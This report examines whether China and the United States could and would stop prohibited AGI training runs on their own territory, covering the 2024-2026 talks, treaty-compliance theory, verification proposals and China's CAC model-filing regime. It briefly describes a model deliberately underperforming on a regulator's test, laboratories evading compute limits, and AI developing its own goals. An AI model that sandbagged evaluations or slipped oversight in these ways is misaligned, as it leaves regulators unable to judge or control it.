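# Whether China and the United States would and could police their own AGI developers

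## What it means for a state to police its own AGI developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. American and Chinese companies are the closest to building it. Officials and scholars in both countries have warned that a developer could lose control of a very capable system, or that criminals and terrorists could get hold of one.

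Under one proposal for limiting the danger, China and the United States would agree on controls and allow no one to develop AGI without them. Neither government can enforce that rule inside the other's borders, so each would enforce it at home and depend on the other to do the same. Territorial policing means that a state prevents prohibited AI development by anyone on its territory, including the state itself. Here, a developer is any company, laboratory, university or state body that trains advanced AI models. Training is the long computation, often on thousands of specialized chips, that turns data into a working model.

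Chinese officials have at least as much reason to worry about an AGI laboratory in San Francisco as American officials do about one in Beijing.

### Why only the rival can do it

Each state can make AI development harder in the other, but only by restricting what the other can get from abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In 2025, China put export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, and cut the supply to the United States, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story.

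Such measures raise the price of a training run and may delay it. They don't stop a run already under way on chips in the country, and the target can adapt. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under license, while China tries to build its own. Short of sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike, only the government of the country where the machines are can have them switched off.

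As training costs fall, the rival's participation becomes more important, because more developers on its territory, including small and obscure ones, can afford a dangerous training run. An outside government might be able to monitor a few enormous data centers and cut off their supply of chips, but it has little hope of doing so with hundreds of modest ones.

In principle, an international inspectorate with its own powers could police developers instead, but neither side seems ready for one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in a May 2026 essay that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Concordia AI, an organization that follows AI safety in China, summarized the essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious safety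 assessment requires access to the model itself, but people in Washington can easily read that argument as pressure for access to sensitive technology, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026).

Policing at home avoids the dispute over sovereignty, and it has precedents in arms control, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each member to forbid banned work on its own territory. Its weakness is that the state responsible for enforcement can itself defect from the agreement, either by tolerating a violator or by running a prohibited project.

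### Capacity, will and credibility

Whether a state would keep its side of an agreement depends on three things that people often confuse. Capacity is the legal power, knowledge, staff and reach that a state needs to stop a developer. Will is a government's readiness to use that capacity when restraint requires sacrifice. Credibility is how strong a rival's reasons are for believing that the policing happens.

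A state's capacity to police its AGI developers, its will to do so, and its credibility with a rival can each fail separately. Suppose a company starts a prohibited training run in a rented data center. Capacity fails if the government is determined to prevent such runs, and its rival trusts it after years of honest enforcement, but inspectors miss the run because the company has hidden it among ordinary commercial jobs. Will fails if the rival has the same good reason for trust and inspectors find the run within a week and could end it that afternoon, but a minister lets it continue because the model promises a military advantage. Credibility fails if the government stops the run secretly to avoid embarrassment. The rival sees only a large data center still drawing power and cannot learn that the machines are now doing something harmless.

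That last failure may do as much damage as the others, because a government that believes its rival is cheating has a reason to start its own project, even if the belief is false.

Evidence that a state could police its AGI developers can be poor evidence that it would. A government that punishes a famous company over a political offense shows that it can make companies obey, but shows much less about whether it would give up a technology it wants for itself.

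### Six questions for both states

Six questions turn these ideas into a test, and Beijing and Washington have to answer the same ones.

1. Does the state know who is training what? It needs some record of where large numbers of chips are, who is using them, and for how long.
2. May it lawfully stop a run before release? A law that begins to apply when a company offers a model to the public comes too late if the danger arises inside the laboratory, through theft, internal use or loss of control.
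3. Can it judge the danger? Somebody has to examine an unfinished model and decide whether it is close to the line, and an official with power has to believe that person.
4. Do its orders reach the developer? Between a decision in the capital and a halted run stand agencies, local governments, courts and company lawyers, any of whom may delay the order or narrow it.
5. Does it punish violators? A fine that a developer can book as a business expense will deter nobody who expects AGI to be worth trillions.
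6. Does it bind its own military and state laboratories? If the rules cover only private companies, a government can move the forbidden project into a ministry and still claim to enforce them.

A state's capacity to police its AGI developers consists mostly of knowledge, legal power, judgment and reach. Whether it would punish a national champion or restrain its own army depends more on will, because either would mean giving up something the government values. Its credibility depends on how much of this capacity and will the rival can observe.

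Both governments seem poorly equipped to judge how dangerous a model is. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the power to stop them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest pool of testing expertise, but it works through voluntary arrangements with companies and does not control the release of models. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, several of which evaluate models, though the network itself does not. Asia Society finds no body in the Chinese government with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI.

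### The developers and the distance between them

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three, along with Microsoft and xAI, have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model alarmed American policymakers when it appeared in July 2026. That month, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models in DigiChina's *Forum* as "approaching the frontier."

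By the end of the year, the gap between Chinese and American models was a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) used benchmark scores to place Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Kimi was then the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Both figures compare released models. Leading American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between the two countries' best private systems could be larger. Bessent thought the gap in chips was larger still, and put Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind."

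Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so each government has a stake in whether the other polices its developers. If only the American developers stopped, the Chinese ones might pass the point where the Americans stopped within the year. If only the Chinese stopped, the Americans would extend a lead that Beijing already dislikes.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have discussed AI formally since 2024, but on narrower subjects than this bargain. The Biden administration had to press for the first meeting. One participant in that effort recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at first uninterested and unhappy about export controls. In this account, Beijing changed its approach after seeing that the world expected the two strongest powers to lead and that talking carried little risk.

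The meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this affirmation in its written account of the Lima meeting, and Chinese scholars treat it as common ground. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, for instance, proposed in May 2026 to extend it to other nuclear powers. The affirmation concerns what the two governments do with their own nuclear arsenals and doesn't limit what AI systems anyone may train.

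The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames its staffing, since generalist diplomats ran it without institutions that had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. The ChinaTalk participant's recollection suggests instead that the channel ended because the incoming Trump administration dismissed AI safety entirely. Better institutions would have fixed the lack of capacity, but not the lack of political will.

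AI talks returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced in writing that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Washington had not issued a similar statement when Asia Society wrote its analysis that summer. On the American side, Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" and of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks.

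They took about four months, longer than the lead that Raschka later measured. On September 24 China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The venue matters for anyone hoping to reach developers through these talks because, by Asia Society's account, the Chinese commerce ministry cannot bring the country's military, security and industrial agencies into line. It adds that the US Treasury has no tradition of leading on AI and only a small staff to coordinate the agencies that do.

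Xi was in Washington on a state visit that same week, and both governments published statements when it ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the ChinaTechNews site, quotes the two statements side by side. In almost identical words, both governments announced that they would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This is the firmest part of the record, because neither government could deny it without disowning its own announcement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, however, kept to "AI."

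The incident channel could one day help with credibility if governments used it to report runs they had found and stopped. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. On November 17, the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). More promisingly, Bessent had said in a New York speech a week earlier that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

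Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of what they said about AI differ. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. The account presents this as Xi's own position and records no agreement on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

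The next day, Bessent made a larger claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" involving AI. Later in the same interview, he described a much smaller promise, a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. By November 28, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

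Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The presidents next plan to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they have yet to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce. So far, neither government has published anything that commits it to stop a training run.

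## The main views on whether the two governments would do it

Neither government has a commitment on record to be judged by, so people base their predictions about Beijing and Washington on each government's interests, institutions and conduct in other fields. Of the four main views, two disagree about China and one concerns the United States. The fourth is that whether either government can be trusted is the wrong thing to argue about.

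### Beijing has the motive and the means

1. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival to its power.
2. An AI that nobody can control would be such a rival.
3. The party can make Chinese companies do as it tells them.
4. It would therefore stop uncontrollable AI at home, whatever the Americans did.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, told CNBC (2024) that Washington had no need to talk China out of building AGI. He thought Beijing had its own reason not to build it: "they want to be in control."

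Tegmark supported the point with a story he heard from Elon Musk, the head of xAI. In 2023 Musk told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would take control of China from the party. As Tegmark tells it, some of them had never thought of this, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. Chowdhury's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* reports that Musk described the conversations after a trip to China in May. That timing doesn't fit Tegmark's account, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, had already published a draft of its generative AI rules in April. Musk himself said only that he thought the warning "did resonate."

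Better evidence that the party sees a threat came in November 2026, when its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that the journal did not call for slowing down.

The most detailed case that the party has the means to police developers is *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities. The paper proposes adding to an existing system. A company that wants to offer a generative AI model to the Chinese public must usually register it with regulators and pass a security assessment, and a national standard lists 31 risks to test for, most of them to do with content. Under the proposal, the company would also have to keep a frontier safety policy,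 a written commitment to take certain precautions once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. The model would have to be tested for those abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

One of the group, writing only for himself, argues that the party should want this. A worldwide AI disaster would hurt Chinese people and their rulers. Prevention would take little work, because Chinese companies already do much more laborious testing to keep their models from saying anything subversive. It would also make Chinese diplomacy believable. American leaders have little reason to believe speeches about safety from a government whose leading developers publish less on the subject than their American competitors. A binding Chinese rule at least as strict as California's 2025 law on frontier AI would be harder to dismiss, and might help bring Washington back to talks.

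This is a good argument for safety policies, but it gives weaker support to the claim that Beijing would stop an AGI project. The party loses almost nothing by making a company write a policy, while it could lose a great deal by halting a project that is about to overtake the Americans. Beijing has not yet even made companies write the policies. Zhang and colleagues report that three Chinese companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and that none had done so. Five companies from other countries had broken the same promise.

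Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Americans use China's supposed indifference to safety as an excuse for their own recklessness. He can be right even if Beijing turns out not to care enough about safety to halt a valuable project.

### Beijing would defect or fail

1. Chinese regulators answer to the party and the government, and cannot hold either to a rule.
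2. Local officials protect the companies that bring them growth and prestige.
3. Companies get around the rules, and their internal watchdogs are too weak to prevent it.
4. The leadership will keep a bargain only while it needs something from the other side.
5. Beijing would therefore keep a promise to police its AGI developers badly, and might end by breaking it on purpose.

These premises come from a 2025 study from a policy sprint at Apart Research, an AI safety organization. The researcher asked how *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would fare in Chinese politics. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Every country would set up a regulator, independent of its politicians, that could shut down training runs, revoke licenses, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

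The study's first objection is that China has no such regulators and isn't trying to create them. In the researcher's scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulators start out honest. Then a laboratory and its friends in local government pressure them. The regulators understate the size of one training run and accept a test on which a model has deliberately underperformed. The concessions add up until the laboratory is close to superintelligence and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

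One of the researcher's examples can also support the opposite view. In 2020 the authorities blocked the share sale of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, at the last minute, after its founder publicly criticized financial regulation. The researcher uses the case to show that regulators follow the leadership. But it also shows that the leadership can stop a very large company within days, and Tegmark's argument depends on that ability. A regulator without independence may enforce a ban efficiently if the leadership opposes the prohibited project, but is a danger if the leadership wants it.

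Local officials could undermine enforcement even if China's leaders are sincere about policing AI developers. The central government relies on provincial and city officials to enforce its rules, but rewards them for growth and investment. A successful AI laboratory brings both, so these officials have a motive to delay an inspection or soften a report. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

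The companies may also deceive the officials who oversee them. *A Narrow Path* limits models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The researcher imagines a laboratory that trains several models, each small enough to be legal, partly on grey-market chips, and then combines them into a far more capable system. Its review board certifies that it has followed the rules, and the regulator relies on the certificate. The researcher admits that this could happen in any country but thinks Chinese laboratories would be more willing to try it, because competition is fierce, profit margins are thin and enforcement is unpredictable. The researcher bases this judgment on other industries, and the study has no case of a Chinese AI developer doing anything similar.

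The last point of failure is the leadership itself. As long as China needs foreign chips and markets, it would risk losing both by breaking the treaty. The researcher expects this deterrent to weaken once China can make advanced chips in quantity. Beijing might then begin a secret project, Washington would respond with its own, and the treaty would collapse. The study cites three precedents: North Korea and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

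The precedents differ in how much warning each country gave. North Korea worked on weapons in secret while it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States announced its withdrawal from the missile treaty six months ahead, which gave Russia time to respond. An AGI agreement could survive an announced withdrawal more easily than secret cheating, provided the notice was long enough. The reasoning also applies to the United States, which, as the researcher points out, has less to lose by breaking the treaty or refusing to sign it because it already has the better chips.

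The study ends more hopefully than the rest of it suggests. The researcher thinks it would be wrong to conclude that governing AI together with China is impossible, and suspects that the United States and its leading laboratories may now be the larger obstacle. China could aim for regulators that are competent and open to inspection, if not independent, as it has in civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects. Party committees inside companies could enforce safety rules. The researcher also warns that foreigners who treat China as incapable of keeping a treaty may bring about the failure they predict.

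The popular version of this view leaves out the institutions. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America can slow down only if China does, China won't, and so America can't. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, used similar reasoning in September 2026 when he ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its edge over China.

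Some Chinese evidence supports the middle step. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount." AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association has no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, and concludes that Beijing ranks frontier safety below growth.

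China's refusals so far are weaker evidence, because nobody has offered it equal terms. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) likewise saw the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. China might still accept a slowdown that bound the United States equally.

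### Washington is the weaker enforcer

1. American AI policy changes with the administration, so a promise may last only until the next president takes office.
2. Power over advanced models lies scattered among agencies, and much of what those agencies do depends on the companies' consent.
3. A company that objects to an order can fight it in court.
4. An American government could therefore mean its promise and still fail to keep it.

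Asia Society provides most of the material for the first two premises. Besides the gap between expertise and authority, it notes that national-security review, industrial policy and diplomacy are also split among different parts of the US government. Many of the officials who run the agencies also change every four years.

American policy can change quickly. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, the new head of CAISI, the government's main testing body for AI models, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), Washington then allowed access to advanced models again while lawmakers and regulators were still debating safeguards. A Chinese official could fairly conclude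 that American decisions don't last, but might also notice how quickly Washington restricted a model once it wanted to.

Chinese writers make related criticisms. A commentary summarized by Caixin Global (2026), a business news service, contrasts China's compulsory filing, licensing and approval before release with an American system that relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian is more concerned with motive, and thinks Washington has moved from governing innovation to winning a race, which makes cooperation on safety hard to defend at home. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* cites the Trump administration's instruction to agencies, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

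In the United States, a developer ordered to stop training can ask a federal judge to suspend the order while the case proceeds. If the judge agrees, the company may finish the training run before the court upholds the order. A Chinese court is much less likely to block an order that the party leadership supports.

Yet the separation of powers that lets a company resist the government also lets regulators enforce a rule even when business or the government would rather they didn't, as the researcher who tested *A Narrow Path* notes in passing. A president can quickly cancel a predecessor's executive order but needs Congress to repeal a law. State law can also outlast an administration. Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally cannot override the frontier AI laws of California and New York without an act of Congress, although those laws require safety frameworks and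 incident reports and do not set up a system for halting training.

Washington's present lack of authority over AI developers may be a choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can do better at regulating AI at home, as China and European states do. If they are right, the lack of authority reflects what American politicians have been willing to enact and is weak evidence of what they could enact after a serious accident.

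China's policy isn't fixed either. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that it has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on the state of the economy and how advanced China's leaders believe its technology is. An American negotiator has to worry that Chinese policy will shift again, much as a Chinese negotiator has to worry that the next election will change American policy.

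### Trust is beside the point

1. The two governments don't trust each other, and a bargain doesn't require them to.
2. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which outsiders can find and monitor.
3. If each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond, cheating will gain little.
4. Each can therefore hold back on condition that the other does, and stop holding back if it finds a violation.

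The fullest plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models of a size that Chinese companies have already built.

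Scher and colleagues also want nearly every other country to join. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

Others support parts of the program. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare the means of verification, which is checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The Center for American Progress concedes that talks on slowing down may look like "a fool's errand" between rivals with so little trust, but thinks not trying would be more foolish. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that both countries could pace development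 "without having to naively trust one another." Amodo is an engineering company that makes verification hardware, so it would profit from such an agreement. Support on the Chinese side is harder to find. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese and foreign experts discussed technical verification at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, but that doesn't show that the Chinese experts want it.

A violation is caught "in time" only if detecting it and responding to it together take less time than the cheater needs to finish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty makes this harder. It leaves existing AI chips in use so that people can keep using today's models, and a state that already has the chips could break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version, which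 relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce it, and they acknowledge that this political will does not yet exist. Some of the tools aren't ready either, and MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a chip's location.

Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, agrees that trust is "both unrealistic and unnecessary" but draws a different conclusion. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that binding agreements "with real teeth" are possible now. He expects each government to act on safety when it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help each side learn what the other understands about the risks but would not give either a promise to rely on.

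Sheehan also insists that Washington should not trade looser chip controls for Chinese action on safety, because a government that acts only as a concession will do the work badly. The researcher who tested *A Narrow Path*, however, recommends including access to markets and advanced chips among the rewards for staying in the treaty. Sheehan's objection is strong for work that takes initiative, such as looking for dangers nobody has yet described. It is weaker for a ban on large training runs, because a reluctant government can still switch off a data center and its rival may be able to check that it has.

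Even with verification, governments would have to police their own territory. Verification can replace trust in what the other government reports, but that government must still be able and willing to stop any run the monitors discover.

### Why states break treaties

Scholars of international law had a similar argument in the 1990s, and it helps explain why informed people disagree so widely about this bargain.

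Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that states generally try to keep their treaties because governments negotiate terms that suit them, officials get used to following the rules, and reconsidering every obligation would waste effort. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous text, a state's lack of capacity to carry out its promise, or promised changes that took longer than expected, rather than on deliberate cheating. They saw sanctions as costly and rarely useful, and recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, help with implementation and ways to settle disputes.

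George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought it proved little, because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. A good record on shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

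An AGI agreement could fail in all the ways that Chayes and Chayes describe. For example, if it limits the "training" of new models, a company may claim that months of further training on an old model don't count. A province may also lack inspectors who understand what they are looking at. The study of *A Narrow Path* is mostly about failures like these, but it also covers defection by the leadership itself, which Downs and colleagues explain better than Chayes and Chayes do. The argument that Washington would fail to police its developers is also mainly about capacity. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, designed their treaty on the assumption that states may cheat on purpose.

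How deep the bargain is depends on what each government would do without it. If Tegmark is right about the party, the bargain is shallow for China, because Beijing would be giving up something it would not have allowed anyway. It would then comply without much threat of punishment. If Gao's priorities are closer to those of the leadership, the bargain is very deep, and China would comply only for fear of losing more than it gained by cheating. The way American politicians talk about winning the race suggests that the bargain would be deep for the United States.

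The two schools recommend opposite responses to a breach, but a rival may be unable to tell whether the other government overlooked the breach or ordered it. A prohibited run in a provincial data center looks much the same either way. If the rival punishes a government that was honestly trying to comply, it may destroy a working agreement. If it offers patience and technical help to a government that is cheating, it gives that government the months it needs. Chayes and Chayes could recommend patience because most treaties survive some violations, but a ban on AGI might not survive one.

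### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can answer, at least in part:

1. Does either country's law reach a model while the company is still training it, or only when the company releases it?
2. When Beijing orders a company to stop, do the company and the local government obey? The case for trusting China's capacity depends on cases like Ant Group being typical, and the case against depends on the smog campaign.
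3. Could Washington stop an American developer before a court intervened, and would the order survive a change of president?
4. Does either leadership fear uncontrolled AI more than it fears falling behind? The answer decides how deep the bargain is.
5. How fast are training costs falling, and how much of the work can developers move abroad?
6. How much of a lead would a cheater gain, and what would it lose once its rival started again?
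7. Could a rival detect a prohibited run, including one in a military laboratory, early enough to respond?
8. Could it tell a government that had tried to prevent the run from one that had permitted it?

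## Whether Chinese law reaches the training of a model or only its release

China has no law requiring developers to get government permission before training a large AI model. Its binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the Chinese public, and since October 2026 some have also applied to companies that send AI technology abroad. Almost none of these rules apply to a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house.

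### From video feeds to chatbots

The CAC built its system for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which video or article a user sees next. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, any provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people had to assess the service's security and, within ten working days of launch, file details of its algorithm in the algorithm registry. The filing included the type of algorithm, its use and the company's own assessment of it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, points out that a deadline after launch suggests the drafters wanted a record and did not plan to approve each service.

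In late 2022 the government issued similar rules for "deep synthesis," software that generates or alters text, images and sound. The new rules repeated the two duties and extended them to companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and again for its business clients.

The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules.

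Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China." It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the domestic public."

Research not offered to the public is therefore exempt, as are many other activities. A laboratory that trained a system to do its engineers' work and used it only to design the next system would not have to file with the CAC, although this is one of the situations that most worry safety researchers. A company that launched its product only in foreign markets would not have to file either.

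The exemption was a deliberate addition that did not appear in the CAC's draft of April 2023. The final text was also more lenient than the draft in other ways. This fits the pattern Singer and Sheehan describe, in which Beijing loosens its AI policy when it thinks China is behind.

The Measures do regulate training in one respect. Article 7 requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and to respect copyright and personal information. But this duty applies to companies that provide a service, and where no other law sets a penalty, the heaviest one in the Measures is an order to suspend that service.

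Research ethics rules apply earlier in a model's development. Since December 2023, trial measures have required institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee, which reviews a project before it starts and may later suspend or end it. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. In principle a committee could reject a dangerous training run, but it belongs to the institution that wants to do the research, and the measures set no level of compute or ability at which it must refuse.

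### One chatbot's way through the registry

A Chinese company that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to people in China faces two procedures, which Chinese lawyers call a "dual registration system." Bit Wise reconstructed them from official documents and from interviews with several lawyers between April and June 2024.

The company starts with the ordinary algorithm registration. This is largely a formality, and for many products the process ends there.

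Because the chatbot is for the public, the CAC will also want what lawyers call a large-model filing, a name the regulator doesn't use. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company applies or waits for the CAC to ask. Either way, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its terms of service, the rules its workers followed when labeling the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

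The company then creates test accounts so that officials in the provincial cyberspace office can use the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, and some sources said that provincial offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing. If the testers dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and lets them try again, which may take several rounds. Companies don't formally fail, but they can be stuck at this stage for a long time.

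Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office publishes the filing and the central office later adds it to a national list. The company can launch. Officials seem to stay in touch with it afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms.

In May 2024, the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45 percent had registered. By that August, 190 models had completed the filing, and by November 2025 the CAC's running total had reached 611 services. Because the CAC publishes only successful filings, these numbers don't show how often it holds a model back.

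### Registration or license

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system works as registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no license before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. On Sheehan's account, the CAC decides which models the Chinese public may use.

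Zhang and Sheehan may have been describing different procedures, since Zhang's account fits the ordinary algorithm registration and Sheehan's fits the large-model filing. For a public chatbot, Sheehan seems to be right, because a regulator that can test a product before launch and withhold approval indefinitely has the power of a licensing authority, even if it calls the procedure a filing.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a handful of lawyers in 2024 who were describing procedures that kept changing. One of them said the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make the process cheaper for companies.

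Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system could become a stronger tool against the dangers of future frontier models. To do that, it would have to apply before a model's release. The CAC has leverage over the Hangzhou company only because the company wants Chinese customers. If a developer expected AGI to be worth far more than any chatbot, it could do without those customers until it finished training.

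The history of the registry suggests that the CAC could make such a change quickly. Article 17 requires generative AI providers to follow the same filing procedure as makers of video feeds. Within about a year of the Measures taking effect, officials had added repeated pre-launch testing without amending the text, so an American who had read only the regulations would have underestimated the system. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise.

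### What the testers look for

Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected the CAC's tests to center on content. The Measures require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values," and the technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 listed risks. When assessors put a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model, at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

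Those pass marks make sense for political slips, each of which does limited harm, but they would be far too low for questions about weapons, where one good answer might give someone enough help to build one.

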